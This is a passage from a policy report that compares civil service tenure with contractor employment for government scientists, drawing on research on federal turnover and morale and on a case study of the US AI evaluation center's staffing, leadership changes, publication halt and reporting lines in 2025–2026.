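|---|---|---|---|
| Career senior executives | 8.0% | +1.6 points | +0.5 points |
| Supervisors | 5.5% | +0.2 points | +0.3 points |
| GS-13 to GS-15 | 4.4% | −0.4 points | +0.1 points |
| All employees | 6.2% | Slightly lower | +0.4 points |

The first-year increase meant about 110 extra departures among roughly 7,000 senior executives. A clash between an agency's views and the President's had the strongest effect in a president's first three years. Over three years without a change of president, about 20% of senior executives would normally leave a high-priority agency that did not clash with the President. The estimate rose to 26% for a low-priority agency that did clash, in a period that included a new president's first year.

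Employees at GS-13 to GS-15, where many experienced scientists work, became slightly less likely to leave after an election. Bolton and colleagues suspect that some were waiting to apply for the posts their superiors had vacated. The availability of outside jobs also affected departures. A five-point difference in local unemployment changed senior executives' annual departure rate by about 1.5 points, nearly as much as a new president did.

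These employees had the normal protections against removal, so the study shows that most protected staff stay through a change of president, but not how many would have stayed without protection. It also gives little guidance about 2025, because no administration between 1988 and 2011 ran anything like the deferred resignation program. The records don't give people's reasons for leaving, and they count a retirement the same way as a resignation in protest.

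### Who stops trying

Personnel records can't show whether employees who remain are working less hard, so researchers have used surveys. Bertelli and Lewis found that federal executives were more inclined to leave when they had little influence over policy, as the expertise model predicts.

Richardson (2017), in *The Politicization of Federal Agencies and Its Consequences*, defined politicization as the concentration of policy influence among political appointees. He concluded that it reduces an agency's expertise by increasing turnover and by discouraging the people who remain from learning more. In a later article based on a survey of federal executives, Richardson found that those whose policy views differed from their appointees' were more likely to see their agency as politicized. Executives who saw it that way were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build expertise.

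This is the most direct support for the model, because Richardson asked about investment in expertise rather than inferring it from program results. But perceptions of politicization are an unreliable measure. An executive who dislikes the administration may describe an ordinary policy decision as political interference, and one already planning to leave has less reason to invest in expertise. The survey shows that these attitudes and behaviors are correlated, but which comes first is harder to establish.

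The Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions' *Survey on the Future of Government Service* (2015) collected responses from 3,551 federal executives in late 2014 and reported a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. That margin covers only chance variation in sampling, so the results could still be biased if frustrated executives were more willing, or more afraid, to respond. Executives also spend more time with political appointees than most laboratory scientists do, so their answers may exaggerate how much politics affects scientific staff.

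*Career Civil Servants' Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding*, which combined a survey with interviews and a focus group, found similar behavior in Israel when civil servants expected to lose their independence. The government was trying to limit the Supreme Court's powers and replace ministries' legal advisers with political appointees. Civil servants who saw the plan as a threat to democracy were more inclined to leave, and less likely to speak up or put effort into their work. The researchers attribute this partly to an expectation of future politicization. If they are right, the prospect of losing protection can discourage people before anyone is fired.

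### The cost of keeping staff who disagree

*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) provides the best evidence for the other side. It matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data to identify the party affiliation of almost two million people.

Among political appointees, the share of Democrats was 49 percentage points higher under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones. Among civil servants, it hardly changed from one president to the next, and party affiliation had no detectable effect on their careers. Civil service rules therefore seem to have served their main purpose during this period, which is to protect civil servants from partisan hiring and firing. The data can't show whether officials pressured anyone to change their findings, and they end before the first version of Schedule Policy/Career.

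The researchers then measured the performance of procurement officers, the civil servants who award and supervise contracts. Using about 1.08 million contracts handled by more than 15,000 officers, they compared each officer's record under a president of the officer's own party with that officer's record under a president of the other party. Differences in ability between Democratic and Republican officers therefore do not affect the comparison.

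Contracts ran over their expected cost by 18.6% on average. When an officer and the President belonged to different parties, the overrun was larger by about 1% of the contract's value. For contracts of at least $25,000, the difference was 1.8%, or about $18,000 on a contract worth $1 million. Longer contracts also had more delay. The effect was about the same when Obama succeeded Bush as when Trump succeeded Obama, so it doesn't reflect one party's hostility to one president.

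Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that officers mismatched with the president's party received harder contracts or heavier workloads. They think morale is the most likely explanation, because in a separate survey federal employees reported more effort and a stronger attachment to their agency's mission when their own party held the White House.

An administration could cite these results to argue that it should be able to replace staff who oppose its program, but the saving would be uncertain. Newly hired supporters would be mismatched once the other party won, and replacing people after every election would sacrifice the experience that seemed to matter in Lewis's study. The estimate also compares the same experienced officer under two presidents, so it doesn't show how a loyal beginner would perform.

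The finding may or may not apply to scientists. A researcher whose field has lost favor could become demoralized in the same way, but a change of president may have little effect on the morale of someone who measures the properties of superconductors.

### At-will employment in the states

Some states have reduced civil service protection much further than the federal government has. Georgia made newly hired state employees at-will in 1996, and Florida made many of its managers at-will in 2001.

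A 2006 study by Krause, Lewis and Douglas of state agencies that produce economic forecasts offers some support for such reforms. It is especially relevant to scientists because forecasting is technical work that outsiders can check against what later happened. According to Lewis, the most accurate forecasts came from agencies where either a political appointee led career staff or a career director led at-will staff.

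At-will employees could therefore do good technical work, as long as their leader was not a political appointee. Agencies made up entirely of career officials did not do best, which suggests that some political leadership can correct the habits of a permanent staff. But agencies with appointed leaders and at-will staff did not do best either, and Schedule Policy/Career creates that combination when a political appointee supervises reclassified employees. The study compared types of agency and did not track Georgia or Florida before and after their reforms, so other differences between the agencies could explain part of the result.

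The evidence from federal forecasts is less clear. Lewis reports that agencies with different structures forecast the current year equally well. For some later years, the Office of Management and Budget was more optimistic than the less politicized Social Security Administration. A rosy forecast makes a president's budget look better, so the difference could reflect political pressure on a technical finding. However, if appointees were causing the optimism, one would expect it to increase with each agency's degree of politicization, and it did not.

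### What carries over to contractor employees

None of these studies followed the staff of contractor-run laboratories. The research on departures and procurement relied on OPM's records, which cover only federal employees, and Richardson surveyed federal executives. Lewis's ratings included Department of Energy programs, some of which probably paid for work at the laboratories, but he compared the federal officials who ran them, not the scientists' terms of employment. The laboratories' own surveys are of limited help because few staff answered some of them.

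Of this research, the logic of the expertise model applies best to contractor employees. An Argonne physicist who spends years mastering one unusual instrument takes the same risk as a civil servant who masters an agency's procedures. In the model, the incentive to learn depends on the chance of keeping the job, whether a statute or an employer's habits provide it. A contractor that rarely dismisses anyone could therefore encourage as much learning as a tenure law. In February 2025, a new employee was safer at a contractor-run laboratory than at the federally run National Energy Technology Laboratory. But a contractor's habits depend on its funding, and a scientist who expects the next budget to end a program has less reason to learn skills useful only in that program.

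Higher salaries could make up for some of the security that contractor employees lack, although no study described here has measured how much. In the invented example, an official who gave up 2 units of pay needed a two-thirds chance of keeping the job. If a laboratory matched outside pay, so that *L* fell to zero, a one-half chance would be enough.

The results on elections are harder to apply to contractor-run laboratories. Senior civil servants leave partly because new appointees take over their agencies and may exclude them from decisions. A laboratory director answers to a company or university whose leaders don't change with the President, so the effect could be weaker. But it could be just as strong at a laboratory whose main subject the new administration dislikes.

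It is also unclear whether the morale effect extends to contractor scientists. They too vote and work on programs that the President's appointees direct, but they may feel loyal to their laboratory or university rather than to the administration, which would weaken the effect of an election. The procurement study can't settle this because all its officers worked directly for the government.

A proper comparison of civil servants and contractors would need contractor personnel records as detailed as those the Office of Personnel Management keeps on federal employees, covering several changes of president. Researchers could then compare scientists in the same field and at the same career stage, and separate departures that followed a loss of funding from those that followed a dispute over findings.

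## The US government's AI evaluation center as a case study

The US government tests advanced AI models through a small center at NIST that recruits its researchers as federal employees. They survived a 2025 plan to fire many of them, but not because of civil service tenure, which most did not yet have. In 2026 the White House gained considerable control over the center, apparently without dismissing any of its career scientists.

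### A new institute with new staff

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, created the center as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). The companies took part voluntarily, and no statute defined the institute's duties. President Trump repealed Biden's AI executive order on his first day back in office, but this did not abolish the institute.

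Most of the institute's employees were still on probation in early 2025 because it was so new, according to Axios (2025). Kelly left in the first week of February. The administration did not take the institute's staff to an international AI summit in Paris that month, where Vice President Vance said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

On February 19, NIST told some probationary employees that it was about to fire them. It was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 people but had not settled the final number, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025). Axios' *Scoop* put the figure at 497, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and most of the staff of the CHIPS semiconductor program, and said the cuts would gut the institute. NIST had roughly 3,400 employees (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump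 administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*), so the plan would have removed about 15% of them.

NIST fired 73 people on March 3, about 15% of the number it had planned, and none were technical staff (Axios, 2025). The institute's researchers therefore seem to have kept their jobs, although it may have lost some administrative staff.

It is unclear why NIST fired so few people. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) reports that the California ruling against OPM's firing directive had just come out, and that OPM had revised its guidance to say it was not requiring agencies to fire anyone. But NIST still fired 73 people, so the ruling doesn't fully explain why it spared the rest. The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, may also have wanted to keep the AI staff. He had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing.

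It is also unclear whether the institute was targeted for its work or because its staff were easy to fire. The plan covered probationary employees across NIST, which suggests the second explanation. But the CHIPS program was another Biden initiative, so officials may have been more willing to lose both groups for political reasons.

Contractor status would probably have protected the researchers from the government's orders to fire probationary employees, which did not apply to contractors' staff. But an administration that wanted to close the institute could have ended its contract.

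Researchers who joined in 2024 and stayed would normally have finished probation by late 2026, unless they had temporary appointments. NIST has not published how many of the center's employees now have tenure, or how many resigned while NIST as a whole was losing 17% of its staff. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who used to lead work on aligning language models at OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

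### Two new names

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that the center would evaluate and enhance American innovation. Lawmakers from both parties had earlier backed a bill to rename the institute, so dropping the word "safety" was not only the administration's idea.

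The testing continued under the new name. By March 2026 the center was evaluating models' abilities in software engineering, cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and chairing a national security testing group that included the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Energy, according to NIST (2026). The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also assigned it new tasks, such as checking whether Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

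In an executive order of September 29, 2026, Trump replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to a White House fact sheet. The center was then renamed a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Neither tenure nor contractor employment gives employees a right to keep their organization's name or mission. The Department of Energy, for example, renamed its contractor-run renewable energy laboratory in Colorado while changing the laboratory's priorities. An elected administration may legitimately choose which risks a testing body studies. The new names alone are weak evidence of politicization, because the center kept testing for many of the same dangers.

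### Burns and Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the center. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. The Defense Secretary had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

The White House pushed Burns out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic, according to a report in The Hill cited in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. The trade publication MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked at Anthropic.

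The Commerce Department gave a different account. It announced that it had selected Chris Fall as the next director, and an official thanked Burns and said the department had "decided to move in a different direction". The department presented the decision as its own rather than the White House's, but it gave no reason, so its account doesn't rule out the Anthropic explanation. Reports also conflict about whether Burns had started the job. Unnamed sources told Mitchell that Burns was still onboarding when the department chose Fall.

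Burns did not have tenure. He was at most a new employee with almost no appeal rights, and if he had not yet started, he had no job whose loss he could appeal. Probationary employees can challenge a dismissal for partisan reasons, but dismissal over past work for a company the administration dislikes is not the same as dismissal over party membership.

Appointing Burns raised a reasonable concern, because the center tests Anthropic's models and he would have been judging his former employer's work. He could have recused himself from those tests, but that would have left the director out of some of the center's most important evaluations. The department did not publicly give this concern as its reason.

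Employment by a contractor might have made Burns harder to remove after he started. Officials would have needed to persuade the company's board or use a formal power in the contract, and the board could have asked for their reasons. But the Department of Energy usually has a say in who fills a laboratory's senior posts. If the Commerce Department had similar powers, it could have blocked Burns before he was hired.

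Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure on July 20, and an official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The department's April statement had called him the center's next director and did not say the appointment was temporary.

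Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, later wrote to Lutnick that, according to public reporting, the White House had ousted both men. Khanna (2026) was probably wrong to include Fall, since reports describe his departure as a resignation. The center's lack of influence may have frustrated Fall. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models. The center had tested one of the models days earlier, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on the decision.

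Tenure protects people from removal but not from frustrations that might lead them to resign. Contractor status would not have given Fall more influence over the Commerce Department. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the center's acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but news outlets had not reported an appointment by early December.

### The halt in publishing

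While Fall was director, the administration began to restrict what the public could see. In early May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month, the department removed the details from its website without explanation.

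On June 2, Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The order let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026). A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center was to keep evaluating models internally.

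Despite the halt, NIST published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. The center and the British government's AI Security Institute, which conducted the assessment, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But according to Khanna, the center had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though it was instructed in the AI Action Plan to publish such evaluations "as appropriate".

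Security plausibly explains some of this secrecy. The Journal linked the halt to fears that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed account of what a model can do might help such people. Security explains less well why results about Chinese propaganda were withheld. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, supported the administration's security efforts but asked it to let the center publish as much as possible.

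The halt also made the center's judgments harder to check, since the public was hearing about its findings from the company whose models it had tested. When the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models after about two weeks, the company said the center's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong" (Mitchell, 2026, in *SCOOP*).

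Chapter 75 gave the researchers no way to contest the halt. Whistleblower law might protect a researcher who reported illegal censorship, but it does not allow employees to release classified results to the public.

A contractor's staff might have been no freer to publish, since the government could have put the same restriction in the contract. Los Alamos, a contractor-run laboratory, punished James Doyle over an article that its own reviewers had cleared. An outside evaluator with its own funding and access to the models would have been freer to publish.

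In documents accompanying their 2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited Britain's institute, which is also a government office, with finding several vulnerabilities. The same documents listed none from the American center, according to Transformer. Direct government employment therefore doesn't prevent a testing body's findings from becoming public. The larger obstacle in the American case was the administration's decision about what to release. The number of reports it has held back is unknown, and there is no public evidence that officials changed a finding.

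### Money and vacancies

The center receives $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Transformer puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

| Funding | Amount |
|---|---|
| The center's annual appropriation | $10 million |
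| The center's total for 2026, including half the loan | About $15 million |
| Proposed in the AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million |
| Proposed in the draft Great American AI Act | $100 million |
| British AI Security Institute | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |

The British figure is an estimate based on two comparisons. The Associated Press reported that the American center's budget was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times the American center's funding and more than three times its staff.

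The American center's exact headcount is not public, but its budget roughly limits its size. The $10 million appropriation would pay about 50 people at the federal salary cap of $197,200, with nothing left for benefits, computing or offices. A contractor could offer higher salaries, but would then have to employ fewer people on the same budget.

Members of both parties have shown interest in giving the center more money. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed an amendment to raise its funding to $100 million, then withdrew it because he could not yet say exactly how much the center would need, according to FedScoop. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center's role into law, which would make the center harder for a future administration to abolish but would not by itself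 protect its findings or its director.

In late September 2026, none of the center's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Six months earlier, NIST had asked its advisers how to recruit AI researchers faster, and the center had advertised jobs the previous winter. NIST gave no reason for the change. The cause could be a lack of money, the federal hiring freeze, the reorganization or the absence of a director.

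Tenure can protect existing staff while the center slowly shrinks, but it can't make NIST replace the people who leave. The Associated Press reported departures without saying how many. A contractor would have been exempt from the hiring freeze, but not from a shortage of money. When NIST hires again, most of the new researchers will start on probation, exposed in the same way the institute's first staff were.

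### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information summarized in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser. About six months earlier, around the time Burns was replaced, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center.

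On November 8, the Associated Press reported that the administration had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who requested anonymity to protect current staff. The center still formally reported to NIST's director, according to the careers page that NIST updated on September 30. It is unclear whether the three officials have moved, or whether the informal arrangement is part of the same plan.

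Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy on such powerful technology. Cairncross gives critics a specific reason for concern because he is one of the center's proposed supervisors and one of the officials who told it to stop publishing. An informal arrangement is also harder for Congress to oversee, because there may be no document showing who approved or changed a report.

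AI companies don't seem to want the center to be weak. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. A company may value government tests that help it find flaws or reassure its customers, even if it wouldn't want an embarrassing result published.

The case for the move is that the center had expertise but little influence. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. The officials who decided on the June restrictions on Anthropic's models seem to have paid little attention to the center's tests, which supports this argument. Some people told the Associated Press that a closer connection could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

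These benefits are still mostly hypothetical. By November the center had no permanent director and no reported increase in its budget. It also had to compete for attention with other new arrangements. In October Trump announced a White House "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar. The evidence for the threat to the center's independence is somewhat better, because publishing has already stopped. The center could still gain influence inside the government while telling the public less.

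Tenure would not prevent a change in reporting lines or a transfer at the same grade. A permanent move to the White House could also weaken the three officials' protection if the administration decided that their new posts influenced policy and moved those posts into Schedule Policy/Career.

The White House could not simply reassign a contractor's employees, but it could have the Commerce Department change the contractor's instructions or send its reports to different officials. Contractor status would therefore have kept the staff more separate from the White House without guaranteeing that anyone outside the government saw their findings. The Information did not name the three officials, and their employment status is not public, so their job protection cannot be determined.

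## Staffing an AI evaluation body under each arrangement

A contractor-run center would probably keep more of its evaluators through mass firings or a hiring freeze than a civil service unit such as CAISI would. It would do no better after a budget cut. Under either arrangement, officials could withhold a finding unless a statute or contract prevented it. The published proposals mostly compare the designs on pay and hiring speed, so how well each would withstand political pressure has to be assessed separately.

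### Three designs

CAISI is already a civil service unit. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding it into "CAISI+", which would have 80 to 150 technical staff, use special hiring powers to recruit them faster, and cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

A contractor-run center would be organized much like Argonne. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor such an FFRDC, mainly to make recruitment easier. New PhDs at AI companies often receive total compensation of twice the federal salary cap, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. A contractor couldn't match the higher figure either, so the proposal also relies on the freedom to publish to attract people. That freedom depends on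 the sponsor, and the Commerce Department largely stopped allowing publication at CAISSI in June 2026.

A new FFRDC also takes time to create. Commerce would have to show that no existing organization meets the need and that its own staff know enough to judge the center's work. NIST announced its cybersecurity FFRDC in April 2013 and awarded the contract 17 months later. At that pace, a center announced in January 2027 would have an operator by mid-2028, and the government would rely on its current civil servants until then.

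In the mixed design, a small federal core decides what to test and contractor employees run most of the tests. The Federation's proposal includes a version in which an enlarged CAISSI would oversee the new laboratory. NIST has already considered contracting out some of this work. In March 2025 it looked for a contractor to develop tests of how well models do software engineering and AI research, according to OrangeSlices' *NIST Sources Sought*.

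### One body, five shocks

The following example applies five shocks to a 100-person body under each design. The numbers are illustrative and depend on the example's assumptions.

- Thirty people are new enough to be on probation if they are civil servants. Five others hold senior policy posts.
- In the mixed design, 20 civil servants direct 80 contractor employees. The core contains all five policy posts and six of the 30 new people.
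- The few Commerce officials who would oversee a contractor-run center are not part of the 100.
- Each shock hits a body at full strength, and officials use it to the full. They fire every probationary employee, for example, and dismiss everyone they reclassify.
- Fifteen percent of the staff leave each year during the hiring freeze. The contractor replaces its leavers at once.
- Costs are proportional to staff numbers, and a budget cut falls evenly on the core and the contractor.
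- The contract gives Commerce control over what the contractor publishes.

| Shock | Civil service unit | Contractor-run center | Federal core with contractor evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing of probationary employees | 70 remain | 100 remain | 94 remain (14 in the core) |
| Reclassification and dismissal of senior policy staff | 95 remain | 100 remain | 95 remain (15 in the core) |
| Two-year hiring freeze | 72 remain | 100 remain | 94 remain (14 in the core) |
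| 30% budget cut | 70 remain | 70 remain | 70 remain (14 in the core) |
| Order to withhold a finding | 100 remain, but the public doesn't see the finding | Same | Same |

If 15% of staff left each year during a two-year hiring freeze, a civil service unit of 100 people would shrink to about 72 (100 × 0.85 × 0.85). At the 6.2% annual departure rate that Bolton and colleagues found, 88 would remain. Under a freeze like the one in 2025, the government could not simply have contractor staff take over the departed civil servants' work.

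The first row is a worst case. In 2025 NIST fired about 15% of the probationary employees it had planned to dismiss. At that rate, the body would lose four or five people instead of 30. Reclassification may remove nobody, since it only makes dismissal easier. Its main effect could be on the behavior of the five people who decide what to test and whom to brief.

The budget cut eliminates the same number of jobs under every design in the long run, but the contractor can adjust faster. Suppose the cut takes effect on the first day of the fiscal year and the civil service unit needs three months to plan a layoff and give 60 days' notice. Its spending in those months would leave enough to pay only 60 people for the rest of the year. A contractor that completed its layoffs in one month could keep 67. The notice period protects individual civil servants but would therefore lead to more layoffs that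 year.

Several shocks may come together, as they did in 2025. If the four staffing shocks hit in the order shown, the civil service unit would fall to 47 people (100 − 30 − 5 = 65, and two years of departures leave 47). The budget cut would then force no more layoffs, because the remaining money would pay for 70. The contractor-run center would fall to 70 and the mixed body to 63. But the mixed body would have only seven civil servants left to direct 56 contractor employees, so each would oversee eight instead of four.

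These results favor contractors partly because three of the five shocks are federal personnel measures. Other shocks would favor the civil service. If Commerce ended the contract and did not replace it, the contractor-run center could lose all 100 people within weeks, while a civil service unit would have to go through a formal layoff. A long government shutdown could also leave contractor employees without back pay.

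The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research group that studies science policy, assumes a salary of $195,200 and an all-in cost of about $350,000 per person, then adds overhead, outside contracts and computing. On these assumptions, a body of 100 people would cost about $46 million a year, roughly three times CAISI's 2026 funding. If a contractor paid $240,000, as in the earlier hypothetical job offer, and other costs rose in proportion, the same $46 million would employ about 81 people. Higher pay could therefore offset much of the contractor's advantage in numbers, although it might attract more capable staff.

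### Evaluation work at the DOE laboratories

Contractor employees already test AI models at DOE's laboratories, where they can use classified data and computers. Staff of the NNSA, DOE's nuclear weapons agency, spent a year probing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment for nuclear risks. The company, the NNSA and the laboratories then developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into benign and concerning ones. It was 96% accurate in tests on more than 300 invented prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, but its accuracy in real conversations could differ.

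In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced a partnership to study what AI models can do in bioscience. Los Alamos has also set up a group to assess AI risks and threats. In April 2026, Lawrence Livermore and a DOE cybersecurity office introduced a testbed to check the security and reliability of AI models used in the energy sector, according to ExecutiveGov's *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*.

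The nuclear project is close to the mixed design. Federal officials at the NNSA drew up the list of nuclear risk indicators and checked the classifier's outputs, and the laboratories helped with development. These projects show that contractor employees can do technically demanding evaluations. They provide little evidence about whether those employees would be independent, because in each the government, the laboratory and usually the company wanted the same result. A finding that embarrassed DOE would test their independence more.

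### What limits a contractor

Federal law reserves "inherently governmental" functions, such as setting an agency's policy or awarding its contracts, for government officials. A contractor can usually gather evidence and give advice, but an official has to make the decision. Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified cyber tests in June 2026, similarly has the director of the National Security Agency determine which models count as "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, 2026). A contractor's staff could run the tests that inform this decision.

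This rule would restrict a contractor only slightly while government evaluations are voluntary and carry no legal penalty. It would matter much more under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025. DOE would run an evaluation program, and companies could not release an advanced model to consumers in interstate commerce until it met the program's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). DOE could ask its laboratories to test the models, but a federal official would have to approve or refuse each one. The department would then need enough civil servants with the expertise to challenge a laboratory's results, because a handful might approve whatever the contractor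 recommended.

Companies give access to their models voluntarily, which is a practical limit on how an evaluation body can be staffed. Under Executive Order 14409, the government asks developers to give it 30 days to examine a new system before they release it to other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CAISSI's 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments (Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026)). A company might refuse the same access to a contractor whose employees also worked with its competitors or might soon join one.

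Some evaluations require access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model, so the CAISI+ proposal includes a computing facility secure enough to withstand attacks by foreign governments. The cluster could be fairly small, with 128 to 512 advanced chips, but the facility would take a long time to build. DOE's weapons laboratories have an advantage over a new contractor because they already handle nuclear secrets.

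Contractors can also have conflicts of interest involving the companies they test. In October 2026 the AI company Scale, in partnership with CAISSI, published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, whose models might be tested with such a benchmark, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. There is no evidence that this affected DualChem, but federal staff would need time and skill to check whether it did.

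The national laboratories also do business with AI companies. Los Alamos has run OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer for research on the nuclear stockpile, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* reports that Congress gave DOE $150 million in 2025 to bring its laboratories and industry together to build AI models for science. A laboratory that relied on a company's models for its main work might hesitate to publish a result that could damage the relationship. A contract could bar evaluators from such partnerships, but that would rule out some of the organizations with the most expertise.

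A center with one sponsor depends on that sponsor for money, access to models and contract renewal. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that sponsors set research objectives and let the laboratory choose its methods. It also acknowledges that DOE's move toward closer oversight of its laboratories led to complaints about micromanagement.

An evaluator with several government customers would be harder to intimidate. In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists suggested that the Defense Department designate existing federally funded research and development centers, including one run by the nonprofit MITRE, as outside assessors of the standards for evaluating advanced AI. These organizations could survive losing one assignment, but they would still have reason to avoid offending the Defense Department, which pays for much of their work.

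### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, shows how much flexibility a government can have without using a contractor. It pays its researchers a normal civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which comes in their regular paychecks and is theirs to spend as they like. The table combines the pay levels in the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI* with a higher level from a 2025 advertisement copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*.

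| Level | Base salary | Technical talent allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505 to £52,505 | £85,000 to £95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195 to £59,195 | £105,000 to £115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230 to £66,230 | £125,000 to £135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

The allowance roughly doubles the base salary at most levels. The institute placed these jobs outside the government's standard pay framework for digital and data specialists so that it could offer the allowance. The government also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*. At level 4, that would be about £12,300 a year, but the job advertisement lists £24,624, which seems to be calculated on the base salary plus the allowance.

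The British salaries are not especially high by American standards. Assuming $1.30 to the pound, £145,000 is about $189,000, slightly below the federal pay cap at NIST. Pay would not necessarily have been higher outside the civil service. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, a British research charity, advertised a two-year post at £45,505 to £51,465, though it may have been a more junior job.

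Britain's institute can employ a wider range of people than CAISI, which requires US citizenship. The British institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor visas, although at least one of its recruitment campaigns did not offer sponsorship. It also takes civil servants on loan from other departments and staff on secondment from some public bodies. A 2024 advertisement from the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, offered these arrangements for 12 to 24 months.

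People on loan have an employer to return to, so a threat of dismissal is less frightening. However, managers can remove someone on a short appointment without a hearing by letting the appointment end. British civil servants have other safeguards, including merit-based recruitment and a commission that hears complaints about hiring, but these don't give a researcher control over what the institute publishes.

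Direct employment has not kept the institute's identity stable or guaranteed steady hiring. The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce and has changed its name twice, like its American counterpart. In November 2026 it had no technical vacancies.

### Proposed legal safeguards

The American bill furthest along is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which would give CAISSI a founding statute. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The table compares the bill's text, as given in the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), with five safeguards that could protect an evaluation body.

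| Safeguard | What H.R. 9363 provides | Threat the safeguard addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Yes, but it expires after five years | Abolition of the center by the executive branch |
| Fixed term for the director | None | Removal of the director |
| Guaranteed publication | None; the director "may" publish | An order to withhold a finding |
| Multi-year funding | Permission for $20 million a year through 2032, but no actual money | A budget cut |
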